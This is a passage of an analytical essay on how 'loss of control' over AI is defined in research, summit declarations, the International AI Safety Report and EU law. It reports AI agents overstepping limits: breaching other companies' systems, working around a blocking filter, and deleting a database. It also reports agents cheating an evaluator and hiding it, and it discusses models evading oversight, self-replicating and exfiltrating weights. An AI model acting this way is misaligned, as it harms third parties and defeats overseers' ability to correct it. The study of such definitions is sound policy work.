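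Some experts think the second description is wrong. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (*The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Uuk and colleagues borrow a distinction between kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under *explicit* control, a system follows direct orders. Under *implicit* control, it interprets orders with common sense, and under *intention-based* control, it does what the person probably wants. Woodward's remark suggests that explicit control held, though even that is doubtful if the agents were violating safety instructions. Either way, intention-based control had failed, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to break into another company for a better score.

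Yampolskiy's distinction also provides some of the best support for the view that control is lost by degrees. A system that follows orders literally is dangerous, so developers give it some freedom to interpret them, but the more freedom it has, the harder it is to predict. Developers therefore deliberately give up a little control before anything has gone wrong.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the blame belongs to OpenAI, because the system did what the company built it to do. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak or unenforced. They say that calling the result a model's loss of control makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery, when existing liability for such conduct gives governments grounds to act.

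Tucker and colleagues are right about responsibility, but the STAMP account can accommodate that. It treats OpenAI as one of the controllers, and two months without detection as a failure of the company's sensors. On that reading, "loss of control" describes something OpenAI did badly. Tucker and colleagues could still reply that few people who hear the phrase will understand it that way.

### Thresholds for cyber, bias and privacy harms

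The obvious objection to a scale for loss of control is that it has no clear minimum. If every loss of control counts, so does a spelling checker changing someone's surname. The worry that false alarms will lead people to ignore serious warnings then fully applies.

But a scale can have thresholds. Wind speed is continuous, but meteorologists call a storm a hurricane only when its sustained winds reach 74 miles an hour. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response matched to an incident's severity, with measures such as circuit breakers for accidents and escalating measures against systems that resist. I think this reply succeeds as long as the threshold is based on the right measure.

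Apollo bases its threshold on financial losses, using a 2011 US assessment that sets different figures for different kinds of event. The assessment treats an earthquake or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event at $100 million in direct losses, and a cyberattack on data at $1 billion. Apollo took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. An AI failure that cost half a billion dollars would therefore count as a deviation, but it would count as a loss of control if Apollo had used the $100 million figure, even though the system would have been equally hard to stop. A threshold based on whether the people responsible for a system could have corrected or stopped it when it mattered would be closer to the idea of control.

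Many cyber incidents fail that test. If a criminal uses an AI system to break into a bank and the system obeys, the criminal controls it, so Bollinger and colleagues exclude such cases. Chin and colleagues can include them, because the bank has lost some control over its own affairs. The Hugging Face breach passes the test, and a less harmful case that Torreggiani and colleagues mention arguably does too. In that case, OpenAI agents hit a UN Trade and Development data hub more than 16,000 times and worked around a filter that blocked them.

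Biased decisions usually fail the test as well. An agency that knowingly chooses a discriminatory rule is still in control, even if the results are unjust. Chin and colleagues cite the Netherlands, where AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. If officials could have checked the flags and changed the system but didn't, they had control and used it badly. The case would count as passive loss of control if they had come to depend on the system so completely that nobody could check it any more.

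With privacy, the test depends on how the data got out. A company that sells its customers' records, or leaves them on an unprotected server, has made people lose control of their data in the older legal sense, but no AI system has escaped anyone's control. Torreggiani and colleagues also report that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government Medicare portal in June 2026. If nobody had told it to, that was a loss of control over the agent, and would have been even if the agent had never opened a patient's record.

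## The case that the catastrophic meaning is the newcomer

Some safety engineers and critics of the AI industry say the catastrophic meaning is the newer one. Compared with the vocabulary that engineers developed for reactors, aircraft and cars, talk of extinction looks like an expansion. They mostly argue about the word "safety", but the dispute extends to "loss of control". People who favour a broad meaning and people who oppose it often assume instead that the catastrophic meaning came first. Bollinger and colleagues, who favour a broad meaning, describe it as a recent expansion of an older, all-or-nothing idea.

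### A baseline from safety science

Fearnley and Habli (2025), two researchers at the University of York, give the fullest version of this case in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the meaning of "safety" has expanded in the way Haslam described for words such as "bullying". They take the earlier meaning from safety science, the study of how technological systems cause accidents and how to prevent them. Under the field's dominant definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. How much risk is acceptable depends on the industry and the use, so nobody can call a system safe in general.

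This baseline covers fewer harms than it may seem to. Harm to "health" traditionally means bodily injury, severe psychological damage, or the mental overload that a cluttered cockpit display can cause in a pilot. Unfairness was at most a secondary concern.

Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for their choice. First, many researchers regard AI safety as a branch of safety science, or think it should become one, and the field has borrowed methods from it. Second, the definition underlies international standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, for cars, and companies often use compliance with such standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties. Third, the definition is convenient because safety scientists broadly agree on what "safety" means, so any later growth in that meaning is easier to see.

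Against this baseline, they find horizontal creep towards two new kinds of harm, systemic injustice and existential risk. As an example of the first, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called in 2023 for an "expansive" definition of AI safety and listed harms ranging from self-driving car crashes to discriminatory hiring and poor labour practices. Under existential risk, their table of examples includes "loss of control", which they illustrate with a superintelligent AI that takes command of infrastructure or weapons and causes an irreversible catastrophe. On this account, the kind of scenario Gruetzemacher wants to reserve the term for is a late addition.

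They also find vertical creep, where a term expands to cover less severe harms. Researchers now propose safety tests for offensive language and for a chatbot's effects on emotional wellbeing, problems that would have fallen below the old threshold for harm to health.

Fearnley and Habli attribute the expansion mainly to the technology. AI systems adapt, converse and operate on a huge scale, so they can cause harms that older machines couldn't, and some of these, such as deepfakes, needed a name. They also mention greater sensitivity to risk, concern for vulnerable users, and politics, since whoever decides what counts as "safety" influences funding and regulation.

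Fearnley and Habli consider the consequences mixed. A broader concept encourages companies to look for more kinds of harm. It may also improve *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use, because developers have to spell out which harms they mean. The main drawback is quarrelling within the field. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun", while some researchers don't want to align themselves with movements concerned about extinction. A vague concept also makes it easier to pass off general improvements in a model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli decline to call the expansion progress or regress. They warn that a concept covering everything would be useless in practice, but that clinging to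 the traditional one could leave real harms unaddressed.

They quote examples of usage but don't count how it changed from year to year. The quotations show that people use "safety" more broadly in AI than engineers traditionally have. But they concede in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with safety in AI, so the uses differ in field as well as date. Their treatment of extinction is also debatable, because the baseline already covers harm to human health, which plainly includes killing everyone. They stress that existential risk also includes the loss of people's agency and of their capacity to create value and meaning. The case for horizontal creep is therefore fairly good for loss of control, which is about agency, but weaker for extinction.

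### Old terms with weaker definitions

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, gives a much less neutral account. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean taking over the engineers' words and weakening their definitions.

Their model is nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, argued that a society has to decide how much risk it will tolerate before anyone can say whether a machine is safe enough. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risk and leave the decision to others. Engineers still work to numerical targets.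 The strictest of four standard grades allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing like this in AI companies' safety frameworks. The companies claim, for example, that a model will not undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but they don't define the terms or give a failure rate. Google DeepMind's framework derives a target from a safety case, whereas engineers set the target first and use the safety case to show whether the system meets it. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds, but AI companies use the word for probing a model for harmful outputs.

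A deeper disagreement concerns alignment. A system that does exactly what its makers intend may still be dangerous, because their intention may be dangerous. Khlaaf had already argued this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which first appeared in 2023, warning that equating safety with a system meeting its intent has allowed developers to "abdicate safety". When Khlaaf and Myers West write about a loss of human control, they mean control over the use of force. An army could lose that control if security flaws led a targeting system to pick unlawful targets, even if no AI system sought power.

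Khlaaf and Myers West show convincingly that the definitions differ. It is less clear that fear of extinction weakened them. They blame that fear together with the idea of an arms race with China, but military demand is an obvious explanation for their examples of hasty adoption, such as the Israeli military's use of error-prone translation models in choosing targets in Gaza. They also argue that speculative talk has detached "safety" from engineering so thoroughly that the US vice president, JD Vance, could dismiss "hand-wringing about safety" while calling for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering. His position is ironic, but he might have said the same thing without the speculative talk.

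Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, starts from the same international standard as Khlaaf and Myers West, which defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Singhal concludes that company frameworks, and laws that rely on them, are about security rather than safety, meaning that they enforce a boundary the developer drew. A gun in a safe that only its owner can open is secure, but a society is safe only if people don't shoot each other. California's law, for example, treats a model's escape from its developer's or user's control as one kind of catastrophic risk. Singhal grants that guarding such a boundary can reduce real risk, but an agent could cross it without hurting anyone or do great harm while staying inside it.

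### Which harms lose attention

Defenders of the narrow meaning worry that minor failures will crowd out catastrophe, while their critics worry that talk of catastrophe will crowd out other harms. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, relays the charge that people who warn of extinction are distracting the public from their own commercial stake in AI (Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*). Around the time of the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" The question stretches "existential" a long way, to cover a threat to one person, and Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads it as a challenge to the summit's focus.

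Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the assumption that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety. They object to extinction scenarios especially when these distract from how risk arises in real systems. In one of their examples, American healthcare providers allocated extra care using a model that measured need by past spending. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's brittle systems and makes practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction.

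*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into steps: talk of existential risk supposedly has effects such as more hype and investment, and those effects supposedly distract from present harms. For each effect, one can ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The paper also notes that many people who worry about extinction care about present risks too, which strengthens the case for oversight now. In experiments, existential narratives did not reduce people's concern about current harms, which counts against the simplest version of the complaint. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

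Kasirzadeh's own data do not fit the complaint well. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which Kasirzadeh wrote with Bálint Gyevnár, reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risk. Extinction had evidently not crowded engineering out of the journals, so the complaint has to be about hearings, newspapers and policy. Journals may also be the wrong place to look for discussion of extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda for people who worry about extinction, observed that much of the thinking on the subject was still informal and that no technical agenda its authors knew of discussed it at length.

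Chen doesn't think a broader meaning of "safety" would solve the problem. He cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of President Truman's campaign against mob violence towards Black Americans. The campaign promised safety from "lawless" violence, which legitimised lawful violence, and reformers ended up modernising police procedure. Chen fears that putting workers' rights and surveillance under "AI safety" would similarly reduce these issues to audits and reporting requirements.

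### One definition from two starting points

Whether the catastrophic meaning is the newer one depends on the starting point for comparison, as the EU's Code of Practice shows. Its definition covers any failure to "reliably direct" a model and names possible sources of the risk, such as deception and power-seeking.

The same wording can show vertical or horizontal creep, depending on which meaning of "loss of control" came first. If the term originally meant an AI system's irrecoverable escape, the list of sources is familiar and "reliably" is the new part. The creep is vertical, because "reliably" extends the term to a coding agent that deletes a database and is back under control within minutes. If the original meaning came from safety science, an unreliable machine that damages a company's property is an ordinary case. The creep is then horizontal, because the new part is the power-seeking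 model, which extends the term to existential risk.

History doesn't settle which baseline is right. Wang traces the catastrophic idea to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, who warned of the "dominance of the machine". The earliest source Fearnley and Habli cite for their definition of safety dates from 1976. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) begins its history of AI safety with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and doesn't mention any engineering ancestry. If the two traditions grew up separately and later came to share a word, neither meaning developed from the other. The engineers have a stronger case that the label is new than that the idea is. Stix and colleagues suspect that "loss of control" is a relatively new name for this AI threat, which would explain why most of the works they reviewed never used it.

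The phrase has an older history in engineering, but that history gives only mixed support for a broad meaning. CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), an international scheme for classifying accidents, records revisions to its loss-of-control categories as far back as 2005. In 2011 it added a note on unmanned aircraft that stray from their flight path after losing their data link. But IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes loss of control in flight as ending in an "unrecoverable deviation" from the intended path. An aviation definition can therefore require that recovery be impossible, as the narrow AI meaning does, even though the harm is a single crash.

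A meaning wouldn't be better just because it came first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) which concept of AI safety people ought to adopt, and they judge candidates partly by how much they help to explain. A newer meaning could be better by that standard.

### What the old standards lacked

If the catastrophic meaning did arrive late, there may have been a good reason. Barrett and colleagues explain that traditional hazard analysis works well when accidents are caused by broken parts, in systems that behave predictably, don't learn and have programmed objectives. AI systems may meet none of these conditions. Stix and colleagues surveyed how other industries use "loss of control" and conclude that none has properly accounted for an agentic system that itself drives the loss. The agents in the Hugging Face breach cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which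 a broken part cannot do.

Khlaaf and Myers West accept that engineers have to adapt their methods to new hazards. Kasirzadeh argues that this has always happened gradually, as when decades of learning from failures turned early aircraft inspections into today's strict airworthiness rules. That process works as long as people can still learn from each failure. They could not do so after an irrecoverable loss of control, which is a strong reason to name it before it happens.

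But this reply is not enough to justify the narrow meaning. The older vocabulary had no name for a system that works against the people checking it, and such a system might do very little damage or a great deal. Its novelty is a reason to add it to the engineers' list of hazards, whether or not anyone can recover from the harm it causes.

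## The wording of international declarations and reports

Official documents are dated, so it should be easier to tell whether governments have broadened "loss of control" than which meaning came first. The most useful documents are those issued in series. Governments issued statements at four AI summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio also led two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, about a year apart. Many of the same governments and researchers took part each time, so a change of wording within a series is better evidence that the meaning has shifted than a difference between two unrelated bodies.

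Three kinds of change are easy to confuse. A phrase may gain a meaning (concept creep), as "loss of control" would if it came to include data breaches. The phrase may instead appear in a list next to data breaches, which leaves its meaning unchanged. Or documents may stop using it, which can reveal something about politics but can't show that its meaning has broadened.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

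In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models and some specialised systems with comparable capabilities. Their phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" also covers deliberate misuse. They did not say whether people could regain control.

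This wording is broad, since an "issue" of control can be trivial and brief. The reference to alignment limits the kind of problem but not its size, and even that limit is loose. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, published by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, a researcher described key aspects of AI alignment as "under-defined". So the earliest summit text doesn't contain a narrow meaning from which later texts could have drifted.

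The words about alignment are also easy to leave out. Later in the Declaration, the signatories wrote only of "misuse and issues of control". The British politician Julia Lopez, summarising the agreement a day later, shortened the phrase to "unintended issues of control of frontier AI". Without the reference to alignment, the phrase could also cover a company that let thieves copy its model. A term could broaden this way without anyone intending it, although none of the later summit texts uses "control" in that broader sense.

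The Declaration mentions bias and privacy in a separate paragraph about the everyday uses of AI, along with fairness, transparency and "appropriate human oversight". This is a case of listing, and we can learn nothing from it about what the signatories meant by control. Cyber incidents are harder to classify, because the signatories were especially concerned about "such risks" in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the phrase refers back to both misuse and control. A cyber incident could involve a hacker using an obedient model, which would be misuse, or a model breaking into a network against its developer's wishes, which would be an issue of control.

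The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued six months later, is much more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. They also wanted to prevent "misalignment".

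The Seoul statement comes closer than any other summit text to the narrow meaning of "loss of control", although it never uses the word "control". It describes an AI system that evades the people watching it. The ministers called this risk "severe", the word they had used one paragraph earlier for help with chemical and biological weapons. Again they did not mention recovery. They also described a capability or tendency rather than an event, and a developer can test for a capability or tendency before anything goes wrong. A model that evaded oversight for an hour before someone noticed and shut it off would meet the Seoul wording but fall well short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition.

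The ministers also planned to decide how high a risk must be to count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The leaders at Seoul signed a separate declaration, in which they noted the safety commitments companies had made and supported the creation of AI safety institutes.

The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris contains no thresholds and no phrase about control, misalignment or the evasion of oversight. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". The only risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity". Most of the text concerns access to AI, energy, jobs and development. China signed the statement, but Britain and the United States did not.

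At the Paris summit, the UN Secretary-General raised a different worry about control. He said that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of a world divided into AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations text of his speech. His concern was who controls AI, which assumes that somebody does, so the speech is not evidence that the meaning of "loss of control" has broadened.

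The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "control" or "safety". One sentence seems to be adapted from the Bletchley declaration, in which governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The governments at the AI Impact Summit (2026) wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported.

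Negotiators had chosen this wording before the delegates arrived. The 10 February draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) already had the sentence about security aspects and is otherwise almost identical to the final text. To restore a mention of loss of control, a minister would have had to reopen a document that dozens of governments were about to endorse.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, found that the 2025 statement by the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, never uses the word "safety". This fits the pattern from Paris onwards, but omitting a word is weak evidence that a document ignores the subject, as the Seoul statement's omission of "control" shows.

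Across the four summits, governments began with a vague phrase, replaced it with a specific description, and then stopped mentioning the subject. None of these steps is concept creep, which would have looked something like a New Delhi declaration warning of "loss of control, including biased decisions and data breaches".

Governments had not forgotten about loss of control by 2026, even though the New Delhi summit's declaration no longer mentioned it. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which has a whole section on the subject, came out the same month as the summit, where its backers planned to present it. India's technology minister, whose government hosted the summit, wrote one of the report's forewords and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

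### Two editions of one report

Independent writers have the final say over both editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, so neither is a government text. Governments nominate experts who comment on drafts, but a disclaimer states that the contents don't necessarily represent any government's views. This probably helps explain why the Report has definitions and the declarations don't, since a definition is easier to write if no government has to sign it.

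For a scenario to count as loss of control, the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead required that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher adopted the newer wording as a narrow definition, but whether it is narrower than the old one depends on the case.

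The 2026 definition can be broader than the 2025 one. Suppose an AI system has copied itself across a country's data centres, and engineers know that cutting off the electricity for a week would stop it. There is a clear path to regaining control, so the 2025 definition arguably doesn't apply. The 2026 definition does, because a week without electricity would be extremely costly.

The 2026 definition is narrower than the 2025 one in some cases. Suppose nobody knows how to stop a runaway system until an engineer finds a cheap fix on the third day. The 2025 definition applies until then, because there is no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 definition never applies, although the people dealing with the system couldn't have known that at the time.

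Some drastic remedy usually exists, at least in theory, so cases like the data centres are probably easier to imagine than cases like the lucky engineer. The 2026 edition may therefore be slightly broader about recovery. The difference can't have seemed large during drafting, because the executive summary still uses the old phrase about "no clear path".

On the other two questions, the term became narrower. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 covered both passive and active loss of control. The 2026 edition limited its section on loss of control to active cases and moved part of the passive problem, including automation bias, to the section on human autonomy.

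The 2025 edition stressed that the consequences of losing control need not be catastrophic, citing computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The 2026 edition concentrates on "particularly severe scenarios" and separates them from existing cases of AI systems behaving in unwanted ways, which it treats as reliability problems. A coding agent that deletes a database would count as a reliability problem. One of the 2026 edition's writers was Charlotte Stix, whose team at Apollo had criticised loose definitions of loss of control. Her involvement may have contributed to the firmer boundary, though this is only a guess.

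The risks listed next to loss of control changed more than its definition did. In 2025, the category of "malfunctions" contained reliability, bias and loss of control. The 2026 edition dropped bias, along with the sections on privacy, copyright and the environment, because it covered only risks that arise from the most advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues left broader concerns to other assessments, including those of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Most of this change was editorial, so a researcher who only counted which risks share a chapter with loss of control might overestimate how much its meaning had narrowed.

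The 2026 edition also added a third condition for active loss of control, which could mislead in the opposite direction. The 2025 edition had discussed whether AI systems would be able to undermine control and whether they would use that ability. The new condition is the environment in which people deploy them, including how critical the surrounding processes are, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, the same model could easily set up new computers for itself if it managed a company's cloud servers, but not if it only answered customers' questions.

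Because of this addition, a government document about ordinary permissions or procurement may now reasonably mention loss of control. Such a document would add to the list of causes and precautions, but it would broaden the meaning of the term only if a badly chosen permission counted as a loss of control in itself.

### Singapore and the UN panel

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, gives "Loss-of-control risk assessment" its own heading in a chapter on assessing risks. The neighbouring headings cover the evaluation of systems, system safety and effects on the wider world, so the document again lists loss of control as one topic among several. The separate heading suggests that loss of control needs its own methods, but it doesn't establish how severe or lasting a loss must be to count. Both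 "loss of control" and "safety" were still in international use five months after the New Delhi declaration left them out.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI provides a better candidate for a broadened meaning. The definition in its press release after the Hugging Face breach covers any autonomous AI system that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop. It is clear about what has escaped control, but it has no minimum level of harm and no condition about recovery, so an agent that ignores its user for ten minutes could meet it. This makes it much broader than the definition in either edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

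This may be drift. The panel came partly from the same diplomacy, since the signatories in Paris reaffirmed their commitment to setting it up. Bengio and colleagues had expected it to deal mainly with AI's wider effects, such as those on fairness and privacy, but it took up their subject with a looser definition.

The breach may have encouraged the looser wording. Both editions of the Report treat loss of control as hypothetical, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. By the summer a real incident had occurred, but anyone using the Report's definition would have needed another term for it.

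But the panel is a separate body, and nothing indicates that it started from the Report's definition and relaxed it. Its wording is closer to the EU's Code of Practice, which had used "reliably" in July 2025. The press release's title also refers to "risk factors" for loss of control, which is more cautious than saying control had been lost. The panel's wording shows that a broad definition had reached the UN by 2026, but one example from a new author doesn't show that international bodies in general had broadened the term.

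### Why negotiators choose vague wording

Diplomats sometimes leave a sentence ambiguous so that governments that disagree can all sign it, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. A famous example is UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories". The Council adopted it unanimously, and governments have argued about its meaning ever since.

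"Alignment with human intent" has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify whose intent. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted that misalignment can refer to the intentions of developers, operators, users, particular communities or society as a whole, which can conflict. If a chatbot discusses a subject that a government has banned, it may be doing what its user wants, while an official in that country might consider it out of control. The United States, China and Saudi Arabia could all accept the Bletchley phrase without resolving such disagreements.

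People outside government also read the Declaration differently. A commenter in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, rated the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought biased training data and outputs were more urgent than distant risks from artificial general intelligence. Both could regard the Declaration as a useful start.

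This does not prove that the negotiators were vague on purpose. Fortune (2023) reported a flurry of lobbying before the summit and called the text a good snapshot of what the signatories then understood about AI's risks and promises. The negotiators may have lacked better words. More than a year later, the 2025 edition of the Report still found no standard terminology for the various scenarios.

Twenty-five of the 27 countries that issued the Seoul ministerial statement had also been at Bletchley, and within about six months they agreed on a fairly precise list of dangerous behaviours. So most of the governments were willing to be specific once they had the vocabulary. However, China did not join the Seoul statement, and its absence may have made agreement easier.

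Vague wording also had a benefit. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an international scientific report, which later defined loss of control, as their Declaration had not. If they had insisted on a definition first, they might have agreed on neither the definition nor the report.

The vagueness matters little as long as nobody has to act on the text. Governments could treat the Paris statement lightly, as the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows. The Council opened a written vote on 5 February, and by the next evening every delegation had approved the statement as a non-binding instrument. The New Delhi text had the same legal status, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). Neither text required companies to report anything, so nobody had to decide which incidents would count as loss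 of control.

If a law copied the Bletchley phrase and required developers to report "issues of control" within three days, someone would have to decide what the phrase covered. A cautious company might report every disobeyed instruction and send the regulator thousands of reports. A less cautious one might count only attempted escapes and report nothing for years. Both could defend their reading, and a court might not settle the matter until long after an incident. The Seoul wording would cause fewer arguments, because developers can test whether a model gets around safeguards, deceives its testers or copies itself. But its threshold of "severe" would still need a definition, which the ministers had hoped to prepare for Paris.

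Even the 2026 Report's stricter definition could cause trouble if a government used it to trigger emergency powers. The cost of regaining control depends partly on the method officials choose. Shutting down the power grid would make recovery extremely costly, so an incident that had not met the definition beforehand might then appear to meet it. Officials would also have to decide whose costs count, since a shutdown that a cloud company could easily afford might ruin the hospitals that rely on its servers.

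## The wording of European and American laws and bills

Legislators can't leave the meaning of "loss of control" as open as the summit negotiators did. The EU, California and Illinois have imposed duties on AI developers that depend partly on the phrase, and members of the US Congress have proposed more. Vague wording matters more when a company has to report a risk than when it only has to study one, because a company studying a risk can pick sensible examples.

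A law defines "loss of control" broadly only if its definition counts, for example, a biased decision as a loss of control. A long list of risks does not broaden the term, in these laws or in the declarations.

### The AI Act's list of risks

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats, word for word, the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. This one lists risks from the most capable general-purpose models. It names issues of control together with deliberate misuse, then chemical and biological weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

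The list is long, but it does not define loss of control broadly, because bias and privacy have separate entries. Some entries overlap, since self-replication is also listed separately even though researchers usually treat it as one way of losing control.

A recital can influence how courts interpret a law, but it creates no duties. Article 55, which the European Commission's first draft of the Code of Practice quotes, requires companies whose models pose systemic risks to test them, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't mention control. The EU therefore put Bletchley's vague phrase in a recital, which no company has to apply directly, and left the details to the Code.

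Article 14 of the Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them for human oversight, so that people can understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. A maker could comply with Article 14 and still sell a biased hiring tool if recruiters were able to override its rankings but never did. The article also covers fairly simple software that nobody expects to escape human control. Counting every mention of oversight in the Act as a reference to loss of control would therefore greatly overestimate how often the subject comes up.

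### How the Code's definition changed

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in several rounds. The first draft, published in November 2024, described loss of control as "issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". The final text, published in July 2025, described it as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

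The new wording is broader in an important way, because it covers unreliable control as well as the inability to control. The old wording would not have covered the Replit agent that deleted Lemkin's database, for example, because Replit was always able to control it. The drafters also removed "autonomous" and "powerful", though removing "powerful" changed little because the final glossary restricts "model" to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

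In another way, the first draft's wording was looser. Almost anything could be an "issue related to" inability, while the final text names three abilities that people might lose. The final text also lists likely sources, such as deception and resistance to having one's goals modified, which the first draft had put in a general list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies.

This is still better evidence of broadening than anything in the summit declarations, because the later definition clearly grew out of the earlier one. But the earlier one lasted only a few months and never had any force. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that even passages left unchanged might not be final. The drafters may have had the same idea throughout and found better words for it.

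The first draft of the Code listed six systemic risks, including "large-scale discrimination" and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final Code lists four: loss of control, harmful manipulation, large-scale cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The same four appear in METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an example policy based mainly on the third draft, so the drafters had probably shortened the list by March 2025.

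The drafters now treat automated AI research as a possible source of loss of control, which modestly extends the term to a new kind of case. They moved discrimination farther from the definition of loss of control. It is now one of many further risks that companies should consider, and "discriminatory bias" is one of many tendencies that could contribute to a systemic risk. This change counts against the expectation that bias would become part of the definition.

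A lawyer could argue that a discriminating model fits the Code's definition of loss of control. The Code says that loss of control may emerge from misalignment with human values, and elsewhere it gives "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of such misalignment. But the definition would still require people to have lost the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model, and a company that can retrain a biased model hasn't lost all of these abilities.

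### What the Code asks developers to do

Companies that sign the Code must assess loss of control for every model it covers, whether or not they think the risk is serious. They write scenarios for how loss of control could happen, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They also set measurable tiers of risk, defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. A company may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

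Some of the suggested precautions closely fit the narrow meaning. The European Commission's final Code counts AI models among "insider threats", along with spies and disgruntled employees. Companies must guard against a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of storage, for example by running it in an isolated environment. Suggested safety measures include defences against a model's ability to undermine its other safeguards.

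The breadth of the definition probably does little harm here, because companies have to turn it into tiers anyway. But a company can also make the duty easy through its choice of tiers. One company might base them on self-replication and evading oversight, and another on how often a model follows instructions. Both could cite the definition, although the second would struggle to show that its tiers measure a systemic risk.

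The rules on reporting avoid the problem, because loss of control isn't a category in them. The deadline depends mainly on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's theft of its own weights
- ten days for a death
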